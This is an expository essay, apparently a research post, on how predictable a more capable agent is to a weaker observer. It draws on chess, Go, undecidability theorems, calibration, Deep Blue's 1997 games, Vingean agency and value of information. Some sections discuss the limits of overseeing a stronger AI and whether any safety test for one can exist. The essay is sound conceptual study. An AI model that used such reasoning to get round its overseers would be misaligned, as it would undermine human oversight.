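One position in which the observer fails isn't much of a limit. To get a stronger one, suppose he copies the agent as well as he can. Let A be the agent's average score against some opponent, and O the best average score the observer can get against the same opponent. When the observer plays the moves he predicts, he loses ground to the agent only where a prediction is wrong. The cost of a wrong prediction is the amount by which the expected score falls if the observer's move replaces the agent's and the agent takes over afterwards. Adding up these costs over a game gives

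A − (average score from copying) = average total cost of wrong predictions

Copying is one of the ways in which the observer can play, so it can't bring him more than O. Therefore

average total cost of wrong predictions ≥ A − O

If an agent is 400 Elo points better than the observer, and the opponent is exactly as strong as the observer, the agent averages about 0.91 points a game and the observer 0.50. Playing the observer's wrong predictions must therefore lose at least 0.41 points a game on average. Ten wrong predictions a game that lose 0.041 points each would be enough. So would a single blunder in 45% of games, if each blunder lost an expected 0.91 points. In games of 40 moves, the first kind of observer predicts 75% of the moves correctly, and the second kind nearly 99%. The argument from imitation is therefore compatible with very accurate prediction of a much better player, and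 the accuracy of real observers has to be measured.

Which moves they get right also matters. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating at chess, faces a related problem in judging whether a player's moves match a computer's suspiciously often. His main principle, in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, is that matching the computer on a move that clearly stands out means much less than matching it when many moves are nearly equal. In one case this left him with only six moves to consider, four significant matches and two clear mistakes, and he judged that result indistinguishable from random.

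By the argument from imitation, a weaker observer must sometimes predict wrongly in positions where the agent's move is better than the one he expected. Confusing two nearly equal moves hardly matters, because he would play about as well with either. He also learns nothing about his own strength by predicting an obvious move, such as a grandmaster recapturing a queen.

### Habits, mistakes and simple games

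An amateur who has studied a grandmaster's games may be able to predict the grandmaster's first ten moves from memory. These moves might be excellent, but an amateur who copies them still has to choose his own moves from the eleventh on.

Predicting a stronger player's mistakes is usually harder. The Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky noted that human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. It did make some, but the professionals couldn't tell which moves they were. If they could have foreseen its mistakes and found better moves, they could have copied the rest of its play and become stronger than AlphaGo.

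An observer who is far weaker overall can sometimes still predict the mistakes he most needs to know about. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, in 14 out of 15 games. Researchers had used another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned from the results that it would overlook a large loop of stones closing slowly around one of its groups. His success doesn't contradict the argument, because he was the better player in that kind of position.

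Like the friend driving to the airport, an AI can be hard to predict without being more competent than the people predicting it. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage about an AI that searches a part of a large space that people find difficult to handle. Its strategies might surprise them even if it were less competent than they are.

In a game simple enough for both sides to play perfectly, neither can be better than the other, so the argument doesn't apply. Plus Magazine's *Practice makes perfect* describes perfect chess, which is possible in theory, as a game in which both players can work out the exact moves through to checkmate. They can do this only if there is never more than one best move. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play, so a perfect player might choose any of them, and another perfect player can't predict which.

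Arbital's condition that perfect play be impossible needs a small correction too. Computers can play Connect Four perfectly, but most people can't play perfectly or predict the computer's moves. The condition should be that the observer can't play perfectly, whether or not the agent can.

The strongest version of the claim that survives these corrections applies to domains where success depends on choosing actions and the observer can't play perfectly. Suppose an agent gets better results in such a domain than the observer could with a given amount of time, information and machine help. Then the observer, with the same resources, can't predict the agent's choice in every situation he might meet, and his errors must be serious enough to account for the difference in results. This is nearly true by definition, because the observer's best possible results include any he could get by copying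 the agent. It still rules out the kind of overseer people might hope for, one who is weaker than the agent and works unaided but knows each of its choices in advance.

### Theorems about programs in general

Writers on the unpredictability of AI often also cite results from theoretical computer science. None of these results compares the agent's skill with the observer's, though they can make the case look much stronger.

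Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and only some programs have it. The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If you had a checker that could tell whether any program will ever print "launch", you could take any program and write a new one that runs it silently and prints "launch" if it stops. Checking the new program would then tell you whether the old one ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case.

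Yampolskiy describes the theorem as ruling out any effective method of deciding whether a program will show a particular behaviour, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. The question is easy to answer for many particular programs. In principle, you can also find out which move a chess program will make within three minutes by running it for three minutes. The theorem holds for very stupid programs as well as clever ones, however intelligent the observer is.

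Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, summarise their example, an AI that runs an arbitrary program and starts hurting people if the program stops. They reply that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator either, and this has done little to prevent people from making reliable calculators. They think the result still matters for an AI that can simulate any computer, because strictly speaking nobody could show that such a system is safe. This seems too strong, since an interpreter for a programming language can run any program, but if it has no means of using the network, nothing it runs will send an email.

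*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) tries to connect undecidability with agents in particular. Its theorem is that for any agent that meets its definition of autonomy, there is at least one property for which no algorithm can tell, for every starting state, whether the agent and its environment will ever reach a state with that property. That property may interest nobody, and "ever" again means without a time limit.

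Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea that some processes have no shortcuts for predicting their outcome. His examples are cellular automata, such as rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. For some of these automata, the only way to get the thousandth row seems to be to compute the 999 before it. Krumm and Müller contrast such processes with the orbits of gas planets, which astronomers can predict without following the gas molecules.

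Yampolskiy presents irreducibility as an established limit on predicting complex programs, but Krumm and Müller point out that Wolfram didn't define it exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function is irreducible if every efficient program for its nth value must essentially compute all the earlier values too. It isn't clear how many functions meet this definition. Wolfram suspected, though "strongly", that human decisions are irreducible, but he only suspected it. Even if they are, an observer with a faster computer could go through the steps sooner than the agent does. Simple automata can be irreducible, so irreducibility isn't a sign of intelligence. Yampolskiy himself also quotes a finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that some irreducible processes are predictable in coarse outline.

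Krumm and Müller's own conjecture is closer to the argument from imitation. They suspect that a universal computer reproducing another machine's outputs must, in most cases, go through some image of that machine's computation step by step, however long this takes. If they are right, the computer in the safe would have to contain something corresponding to the cook's thoughts of his late Canadian wife, which led him to choose the omelette. Exact prediction of an agent would then typically involve making something like a copy of it. Unlike Rice's theorem, the conjecture is about typical cases, but Krumm and Müller could not prove it and were still looking for the right way to state it.

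### Contrarians and complex sequences

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied their method to decisions. The argument starts with a numbered list of all deciders, meaning programs that answer yes or no within a time limit T, with silence counting as no. If some method could predict, also within T, how any decider would answer any question, somebody could use it to build a contrarian program. Given question k, the contrarian would predict decider k's answer to that question and give the opposite. It would also finish within T, so it would be on the list, say as number 57. Asked question 57, it would give the opposite of its own predicted answer, so the prediction would be wrong. Any method that works for every decider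 must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

This is a worst case, and a predictor with enough extra time can predict the contrarian's answers. Lloyd notes that they take at most on the order of T² steps to compute. He also writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but the proof shows only that some decisions take longer to predict than to make.

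Contrarians, agents that act against predictions about them, also exist outside mathematics. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who finds out which move the opponent expects will choose a different one. The worst case therefore matters when an agent can learn of a prediction and gains by making it false, but a weak player can falsify a prediction just as well as a strong one.

The theorem that most resembles the argument from imitation is in Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. It concerns predictors that see the digits so far in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one, with unlimited time and memory. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity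 up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a fixed constant.

For any predictor, the proof constructs another contrarian, a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it fails on a sequence hardly more complex than itself.

The theorem is about predictors that must cope with every sequence up to some level of complexity. Legg proved almost the opposite for particular sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if the sequence begins with a billion random digits. A single short program can also learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. A machine that produces its digits at a steady pace is well within this limit, however clever it is. The short program is useless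 in practice, because after 100 digits it would already have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. But this difficulty comes from computing time, and the theorem is about the length of the predictor.

Complexity in Legg's sense is also a poor measure of skill. A program that plays chess perfectly by trying every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, so its complexity is low, though no computer could finish running it. A long list of random digits has high complexity but can't play chess.

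### Whether prediction is the more basic safety problem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than alignment, which means giving them values that match our own. To know that a system is aligned, you need to predict what kinds of outcome it will work towards. They accept that nobody needs to foresee every output, only whether the outcomes will fall within a target set, such as those in which humanity survives.

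Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether knowing a system's goal is enough to predict its behaviour, as it seems to be with a Go program that is trying to win, depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, you have to predict the behaviour before you can know the goal. If the system acquired its goal in training, you may be wrong about what it acquired. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may have acquired the goal of being on red ground, and start painting the floor red once it has paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a goal engineers built in directly would solve the problem, but consider this a fantasy for the kinds of system that look most promising.

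Nobody can be confident that a system is aligned without predicting something about it. The claim that prediction is more basic than alignment is more doubtful, since an observer who managed to learn the system's goal would have one of the best guides to its results. Prediction alone isn't enough for safety, because a system might be predictably harmful.

They also suspect that the prediction problem has no solution. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. A safety test would have to be simpler than the system it tests, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the test on itself and learn the outcome of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts their premise. They conclude that there can be no such test.

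But knowing the range a decision will fall within isn't the same as knowing the decision. A chess program can establish that it will choose a legal move, because its list of options contains no others, but it still has to search to determine which one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't work against tests that give probabilities, since people often predict their own choices with confidence, such as not having ice cream for dinner. They want any such test to have a provable margin of error. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, as a reason to think that the controller would have to be about as complex as the AI. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modeling everything in the room, so the theorem can't mean that every regulator must be about as complex as the system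 it regulates.

The surviving argument from imitation only partly supports their pessimism. Anyone who approves a more capable system has to do so without knowing its exact actions, as Arbital points out about agents that build their own successors. But the argument gives no reason to think that an observer can't tell whether the outcomes will fall in the target set, because knowing this wouldn't enable him to choose as well as the agent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. He can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over, because it can only produce moves. Nobody has a comparable list of what an AI agent with internet access and a bank account can and can't do.

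## How the result can be predictable when the moves are not

A novice facing a strong chess program can be sure that it won't knock over the board and that he will lose. Yudkowsky imagined a chess player to show that the novice can't be predicting his loss by forecasting that the program will make good moves and adding up their effects.

### A machine that plays what an amateur expects

Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games of chess a year, imagines himself in a box. Somebody passes him chess positions, and for each one he writes down how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move. He knows a little about how Kasparov would play. For example, Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn two squares than the king's knight's pawn, and he won't make a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him. A computer outside the box then picks a move at random, giving each move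 the probability Yudkowsky wrote down. He calls this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov".

Suppose Yudkowsky comes out of the box and plays against RYK. At every turn, he makes the same forecast of its next move as he would if he were playing Kasparov. Yet he expects to beat RYK easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

RYK plays even worse than Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky always plays the best move he can see, while RYK plays that move only some of the time. How well a machine like RYK plays depends on how much its forecaster knows about chess. One reader proposed a stronger version, in which Kasparov supplies the probabilities for his own moves, and predicted that it would beat any amateur. A forecaster who knew only the rules would give every legal move the same probability, so his machine would move completely at random.

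### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated if the things he gives a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about Kasparov's moves by giving every legal move the same probability. If there are 37 legal moves, each gets a probability of 1/37, and exactly one of them will happen, so things given that probability happen one time in 37. The forecast is still useless, because it doesn't favour any move over another.

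Yudkowsky compares two people answering ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets nine right, and the other is 80% sure and gets eight right. They are equally well calibrated, but the first is better at telling true answers from false ones, which he calls discrimination. The blog post *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), which describes a statistical model of chess players' moves, similarly uses broken watches to illustrate that forecasts can fit well in aggregate while each one is useless.

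A reader found an awkward consequence of the definition. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, someone who gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of his 50% predictions come true. If he changes his forecast to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, his calibration becomes terrible, because the outcome he gives 49.9% happens 99% of the time.

We can compare forecasts better by measuring how surprising the events were. If an event to which the forecaster gave probability p happens, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. The 50% forecaster averages 1 bit per toss and the 49.9% forecaster 1.003 bits, so they are about equally bad, while someone who gives heads a 99% chance averages only 0.08 bits. A forecaster who gives each of 37 moves an equal chance averages 5.2 bits per move.

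But Yudkowsky couldn't tell Kasparov from RYK by calibration or average surprise. Suppose Yudkowsky's forecasts of Kasparov's moves are calibrated. Kasparov then plays one in ten of the moves Yudkowsky gave a 10% chance, one in a hundred of those he gave a 1% chance, and so on. RYK does the same by design. Over many games, the two would surprise Yudkowsky equally often and by the same amount on average.

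Kasparov and RYK differ in which of the unlikely moves they play. Suppose there are 1,000 positions in which Kasparov could sacrifice his queen for no reason the amateur can see, and the amateur gives each sacrifice a 1% chance. In ten of the positions the sacrifice wins by force, and in the other 990 it just loses the queen. The amateur can't tell which are which, but Kasparov can, so he plays the ten that win. RYK also makes about ten of the sacrifices, so the 1% forecasts are right for both players, but RYK picks them at random, and nearly all of them lose the queen.

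This also answers a reader's objection that a calibrated amateur would give zero probability to a dreadful move that Kasparov would never make, so RYK would never make it either. The amateur would do this if he could recognise dreadful moves, but he can't, so he has to give them the same small probability as brilliant ones.

### Why the amateur's beliefs don't add up

There is still something odd about what the amateur believes. In chess, the moves determine the result. If he has a probability for every move in every position, and has decided how he will reply, then multiplying the probabilities of the opponent's moves gives the probability of any particular game:

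P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2) × … × P(last move)

Adding up P(game) over all the games that he loses would give his chance of losing. His forecasts for Kasparov and RYK are identical, so this sum must be the same for both. Yet he is confident that he will lose to Kasparov and beat RYK.

He can hold both beliefs only because he can't calculate the chance of each result from his forecasts of the moves. With 37 legal moves at each of the opponent's 40 turns, he would have to consider about 5 × 10⁶² games. If he could, he would get the correct chance of losing to RYK, which really does choose its moves with those probabilities, but he would greatly underestimate his chance of losing to Kasparov. He would then have to revise his forecasts of Kasparov's moves, and with that much computing power he could, because he could work out which queen sacrifices win. Without it, he has to forecast the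 result from something else, such as the players' ratings.

The passenger on the way to the airport doesn't face this difficulty, because where a car ends up depends on the streets as well as the turns. A passenger who reasoned perfectly but had no map could give each turn the same probability whether his friend or a die was choosing. He could still consistently expect only the friend to reach the airport, because he believes that the friend's turns fit the streets and the die's don't. One reader suggested treating chess the same way, as a game in which one side has information that the other lacks. This works if "this sacrifice wins" counts as a hidden fact. But the amateur knows the rules and can see the position, and together these determine whether the sacrifice wins, so he can be unsure only because he can't work out all the consequences of what he knows.

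### Efficient agents and market prices

To read Kasparov's surprising moves as good ones, the amateur has to believe that Kasparov's plan is always at least as good for winning as the best plan the amateur can think of. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls this instrumental efficiency relative to the amateur. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. For example, a superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you had good reason to think its estimate was 10% too high, the AI could use the same reason to correct it.

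The article compares epistemic efficiency to the prices of heavily traded shares. These prices can be badly wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but nobody can reliably say a month ahead which large American companies' shares will move by 10%. Someone who claims to be able to may well have been lucky. A reader who had just lost confidence in a trading game said that, against efficient opponents, any single bet might make money because the market might be wrong, but that they expected to lose on average.

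The comparison doesn't extend to plans, because a market price is an estimate, not a choice of action. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design a thorium reactor so well that any design that seems better must have an overlooked flaw.

Chess programs are a closer match. An ordinary person should treat a modern program as efficient, since it won't make any mistake he could recognise. A grandmaster with hours to think has less reason to do so. According to Arbital, even when a program plays far better than any human, an apparent mistake may be a real one. Arbital also says that companies are not efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had recognised a mistake that the company went on making for years.

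In comments under the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questions how important the concept of efficiency is. He takes it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", and points out that most arguments about superintelligence need only a system that is smarter in some ways. He thinks that neither the danger from an AI system nor its economic value changes much when it overtakes people at everything. He says efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none, and that assuming it makes the safety problem easier.

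A reply defends efficiency as something to expect from enough thinking power, and as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will take some action even though they can think of a better way for it to get what it wants. It concedes that the assumption is often stronger than an argument needs. But it also suggests that a program must be efficient at chess to play at a superhuman level, which conflicts with the article's own account of chess programs. The Go program KataGo was also far stronger than any human, yet it made an error that an amateur could predict.

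Christiano seems right about forecasts of results. To be confident Kasparov will win, you only need to think he will play better than his opponent over the whole game, and he can do that while making mistakes you would have avoided. You can draw conclusions from a single move only if his play is close to efficient.

### How to read a surprising move

Suppose someone predicts that an AI that wants only paperclips will choose plan X, and you can think of a plan Y that would make more of them. If the AI is efficient relative to you, it won't choose X unless Y has a flaw you missed or X will produce more paperclips than you think. Similarly, if a chess player that is efficient relative to you makes a move you didn't expect, either that move is better than you thought or the one you expected is worse. The surprise is therefore good evidence that the move beats the alternatives, but weaker evidence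 that the player's position is good, because a player in trouble may make an odd move when the other options are worse.

How strong the evidence is depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Let g be the share of such surprising moves that are really good, and let ε be how often the agent plays one that isn't. If it plays all the good ones, the odds that a surprising move you have just seen is good are

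g : (1 − g) × ε

The table applies this to the 1,000 queen sacrifices, of which ten win.

| Player | Winning sacrifices played | Losing sacrifices played | Chance that a sacrifice you see is a winning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never plays a losing one | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Plays a losing one 1 time in 1,000 | 10 | about 1 | 91% |
| Plays a losing one 1 time in 100 | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| RYK | about 0.1 | about 9.9 | 1% |

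An unexpected move from an efficient player is thus evidence that the move is good, while the same move from RYK is evidence of a blunder. Many real agents fall between these extremes. For example, one Arbital reader estimated that when an instruction from Google Maps looks stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

Yudkowsky's remark that he becomes surer of losing the more his opponent surprises him holds only up to a point. Suppose a move looks so bad that only one in 100,000 like it would be good, and the agent makes such a move by mistake once in 1,000 opportunities. The chance that the move is good is then only about 1%. Beyond a certain point, a stranger move is more likely to be a mistake than a good move.

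### Deep Blue's rook move

In the first game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the machine was in a bad position when it moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move. It lost the game a move later. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston repeats the popular account from Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. In that account, a bug produced the move, but Kasparov decided that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" and never recovered his confidence.

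There is good evidence for the bug. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, says in a radio story by Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game and switched at the last second to a completely different one. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives more detail in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which a poster quotes in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Deep Blue was going to move the rook to f5, but a fault in its clock handling made it play a random move, as it had in a training game. A team member fixed the fault that night.

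The evidence that the move fooled Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it, but he calls the rest his theory. In the same radio story, Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard relays Kasparov's response that the idea is ridiculous and the move had no effect on him.

Accounts closer to the event also point to the second game. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) describe Kasparov as exuberant when he took questions from the audience after game one, and write that he had every reason to be satisfied because the machine had played just as he expected. They don't mention the rook move. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* also places the start of his suspicions in game two. Some retellings combine the two games. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on a refined move of "defending while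 ahead" and attributes it to the bug, but Deep Blue wasn't ahead at the end of game one.

At least one expert who wasn't playing does seem to have taken the rook move as a sign of deep search. In the forum thread, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed the story of the bug. According to another poster, he had suggested that the move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant it was searching extremely deeply. That reasoning applies the surprise rule to a faulty machine. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug once someone quoted Hsu's book.

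The second game is a better test of the rule, because Deep Blue surprised Kasparov with a good move and then made a mistake. Kasparov expected it to go after material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's best players could find. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue first rated the queen move higher, but a deeper search showed that the move would give Kasparov too much in return. In the machine's log, which Hyatt posted, the queen move's score falls from 55 to 32 when the search goes one step deeper, and the bishop move scores 37. The rule worked here because the move Kasparov expected was worse than it looked.

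Later in the game, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking its king forever. The draw was slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search. Kasparov missed it too and resigned. According to Greengard, Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a human, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". If so, Kasparov had started to treat Deep Blue as efficient relative to himself, which it wasn't, and so gave up half a point in a match he lost by one.

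### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* had objected that thermostats and pinball machines also lead to known results by unknown steps. RYK suggests comparing these machines with a chess champion by replacing each step with a random draw from the observer's own forecast and checking whether the result stays the same.

An observer's forecast of where a pinball will end up is just his forecasts of the steps put together. If the ball went left or right at each bumper with whatever odds he gives, it would still end up in the hole at the bottom.

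Suppose you can't see the thermometer or the weather, and you think the thermostat has the heating on about 40% of the time. If someone replaced it with a device that switched the heating on at random for 40% of the time, you could forecast when the heating would be on just as well as before, but the room would get too hot on mild days and too cold in a frost. In this respect the thermostat is like Kasparov and unlike the pinball, because its actions depend on what will bring about the result.

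Even the surprise rule works for a thermostat. If the heating comes on unexpectedly, the room is probably colder than you thought, perhaps because someone left a window open. If you know the thermostat is faulty, you learn much less.

The thermostat has no way around a new obstacle. If you unplug the heater, the room goes cold, whereas a driver who meets a closed road takes another, even if it leads away from the airport for a while. One reader observed that water flowing under gravity can't do this, since it never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A thermostat is also easy to predict once you can read the thermometer, but an amateur who can see the whole chessboard still can't predict Kasparov's moves.

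When an agent corrects its own mistakes, forecasting one step at a time can make the result look much less certain than it is. Suppose the friend driving to the airport takes a wrong turn at 5% of junctions and passes 20 of them. The chance that he makes no mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, yet he will almost certainly arrive, because he will notice a wrong turn and go back. Another reader compared this to interval arithmetic, a way of checking a calculation by carrying an upper and a lower bound through every step. When a method approaches the right answer gradually, correcting itself as it goes, these bounds can become very wide even though the actual error is tiny.

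### Systems that are predictable only in outline

Many other systems are like the pinball in that nobody can follow the details, but the overall behaviour is fairly simple. A cubic metre of ordinary air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) describes how the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. People can still predict the pressure of the air.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such outlines in the 256 simplest cellular automata, including some that Wolfram believed have no shortcuts. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only part of the information in each block, and searched for another automaton that could predict the blocks. A grouping counted only if running the original automaton and then summarising the cells gave exactly the same answer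 as summarising first and then running the new one. They found a suitable grouping for 240 of the 256.

One example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. A much simpler automaton, rule 128, then predicts the blocks perfectly. This works because under rule 146 an unbroken run of three or more black cells loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three or more forms. A run of 21 black cells therefore shrinks to a single cell in ten steps, regardless of the surrounding cells.

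Other outlines are less informative. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and mathematicians have proved that it has no general shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld report just one fully predictable outline for it, which shows only that a particular five-cell pattern never appears after the start. They couldn't find any grouping for the remaining 16 automata, and they didn't know whether they lacked the computing power or there was a deeper reason.

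A system with unpredictable details may still have a predictable outline, but not every outline is predictable, and the predictable ones may not be interesting. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for predictable outlines by trying one grouping after another. A capable agent's goal is a clue to which outline to try. Someone who knows that Kasparov wants to win can try to predict who will win the game, rather than which squares will be empty at the end.

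Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, tried to measure the difference between steps and results in trained agents that control a simulated running robot. They compared the uncertainty about the next state, given the current state and action, with the uncertainty about the current state and action, given the next state. The second uncertainty was larger for the agents, while the two were about equal for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. This fits the idea that many different actions lead to the same result, but it isn't a sign of purpose, because a robot that moved at random could show it too. By the arithmetic of entropy, the second uncertainty minus the first always equals the uncertainty about the current state and action together minus the uncertainty about the next state.

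### Vingean agency

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses the term "Vingean agency" for a kind of agency that depends on the observer knowing less than the agent. For example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he knows what she wants, and he expects her actions to serve that goal at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He understands her only as something that pushes the world towards her goal.

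Bob doesn't need a separate account of Alice's beliefs, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. His best guess about what she believes is whatever he believes himself. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. This is the surprise rule again, with Bob learning about the world from Alice's action.

If Bob comes to know more than Alice, her Vingean agency disappears. He can work out where she will go, and if she turns left when he knows that the cheese is on the right, he learns only that she is mistaken. Demski's example is ants, which have very little Vingean agency for him because he already understands how they find the food in his house. He still usually finds it easier to think simply that ants find food.

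A reader didn't see why this should be a problem. Someone who tracked every molecule in and around a helium balloon could predict that it will rise without using the concept of density, but density still explains why it rises. Demski replied that he was worried about expected utility theory. Its main theorems assume the viewpoint of someone who already knows every choice the agent would make and works out goals and beliefs that fit those choices. No choice is surprising from that viewpoint, so the theory can miss something that matters a great deal to an observer with limited knowledge.

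Most real cases lie between Demski's two extremes, because the agent and the observer each know some things the other doesn't. Another reader pointed out that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would have trouble working out certain facts about the world if nobody had given it any information. In these cases Bob does need to keep track of Alice's beliefs, as with the delivery drone whose map placed the customer's home on a motorway.

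According to Greengard, Kasparov went into his second game against Deep Blue believing he had computers figured out, and set the kind of trap they had always fallen into. When Deep Blue avoided it, he went almost to the other extreme and trusted the machine's judgement over his own. Deep Blue could calculate much better than he could, but only to a certain depth, and the draw he missed was just beyond it.

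## Why a larger advantage in capability widens the gap

A storm has closed some of the ten routes from a town to the coast. An observer thinks route 1 has a 60% chance of being open and each of the other nine has a 50% chance, all independently. Ann, Ben and Cara all want to reach the coast, and each has time to try only one route. The observer knows how much each of them can see, but he can't see any of the routes.

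Ann knows no more than the observer. She takes route 1 because it has the best chance, and she gets through 60% of the time.

Ben can see routes 1 and 2 from his window.

| What Ben sees | Probability | What he does | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Picks one of the two at random | 100% |
| Only route 1 open | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Takes route 1 | 100% |
| Only route 2 open | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Takes route 2 | 100% |
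| Neither open | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Tries one of the other eight at random | 50% |

Ben gets through 80% + 10% = 90% of the time. He takes route 1 in 15% + 30% = 45% of cases, route 2 in 35%, and each of the others in 2.5%.

Cara has a live map of all ten routes and picks an open one at random. She fails only if every route is closed, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.08%, so she gets through 99.9% of the time. She takes route 1 only if it is open and she picks it. If k of the other routes are also open, her chance of picking it is 1/(1 + k), which averages almost exactly 0.2. She therefore takes route 1 in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of cases, and each of the others in just under 10%.

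Entropy is a single figure for how spread out such probabilities are. It is the average surprise, in bits, of an observer who has the probabilities right:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

It is 0 when one option is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and 3.32 bits for ten equally likely routes.

| Driver | Gets through | Takes route 1 | Entropy of the route | Entropy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 100% | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |
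| Ben | 90% | 45% | 2.11 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Cara | 99.9% | 12% | 3.32 bits | 0.01 bits |

This is a small example of Vingean uncertainty. The more a driver can see, the less sure an observer is about which route the driver will take, and the more sure that the driver will reach the destination.

Some of the spread comes from Cara's habit of choosing at random. Suppose she always takes the lowest-numbered open route instead. She then takes route 1 in 60% of cases, route 2 in 20%, route 3 in 10% and so on, and the entropy falls to 1.77 bits. If Ben had the same habit, and tried route 3 when routes 1 and 2 were closed, the entropy of his choice would be 1.37 bits. Cara's extra information would still make her choice more spread out than Ben's, but the observer's best guess would be right 60% of the time for either of them.

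The example also doesn't fit Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. Even when the drivers choose at random, seeing two routes adds 2.11 bits and seeing the other eight adds only 1.21, because a choice among ten routes can't have more than 3.32 bits of entropy.

### Why information that helps the agent makes it harder to predict

Ben and Cara do better than Ann because they can look before they choose. The statistician I. J. Good published a general theorem about this in 1967. Suppose an agent can make a free observation before it acts, and will then take the act with the highest expected utility given what it has seen. If e is a possible result of the observation and a is an available act, then

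Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the results and each maximum over the acts. The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it acts straight away.

An agent that acts straight away has to choose the same act whatever an observation would have shown. An agent that looks first could still choose that act every time, so it can't expect to do worse, and it can switch whenever the result makes another act better. Suppose Ann gets a free look at route 2. If it is open, she takes it and is sure to get through. If it is closed, she takes route 1 and has a 60% chance. Her overall chance rises from 60% to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

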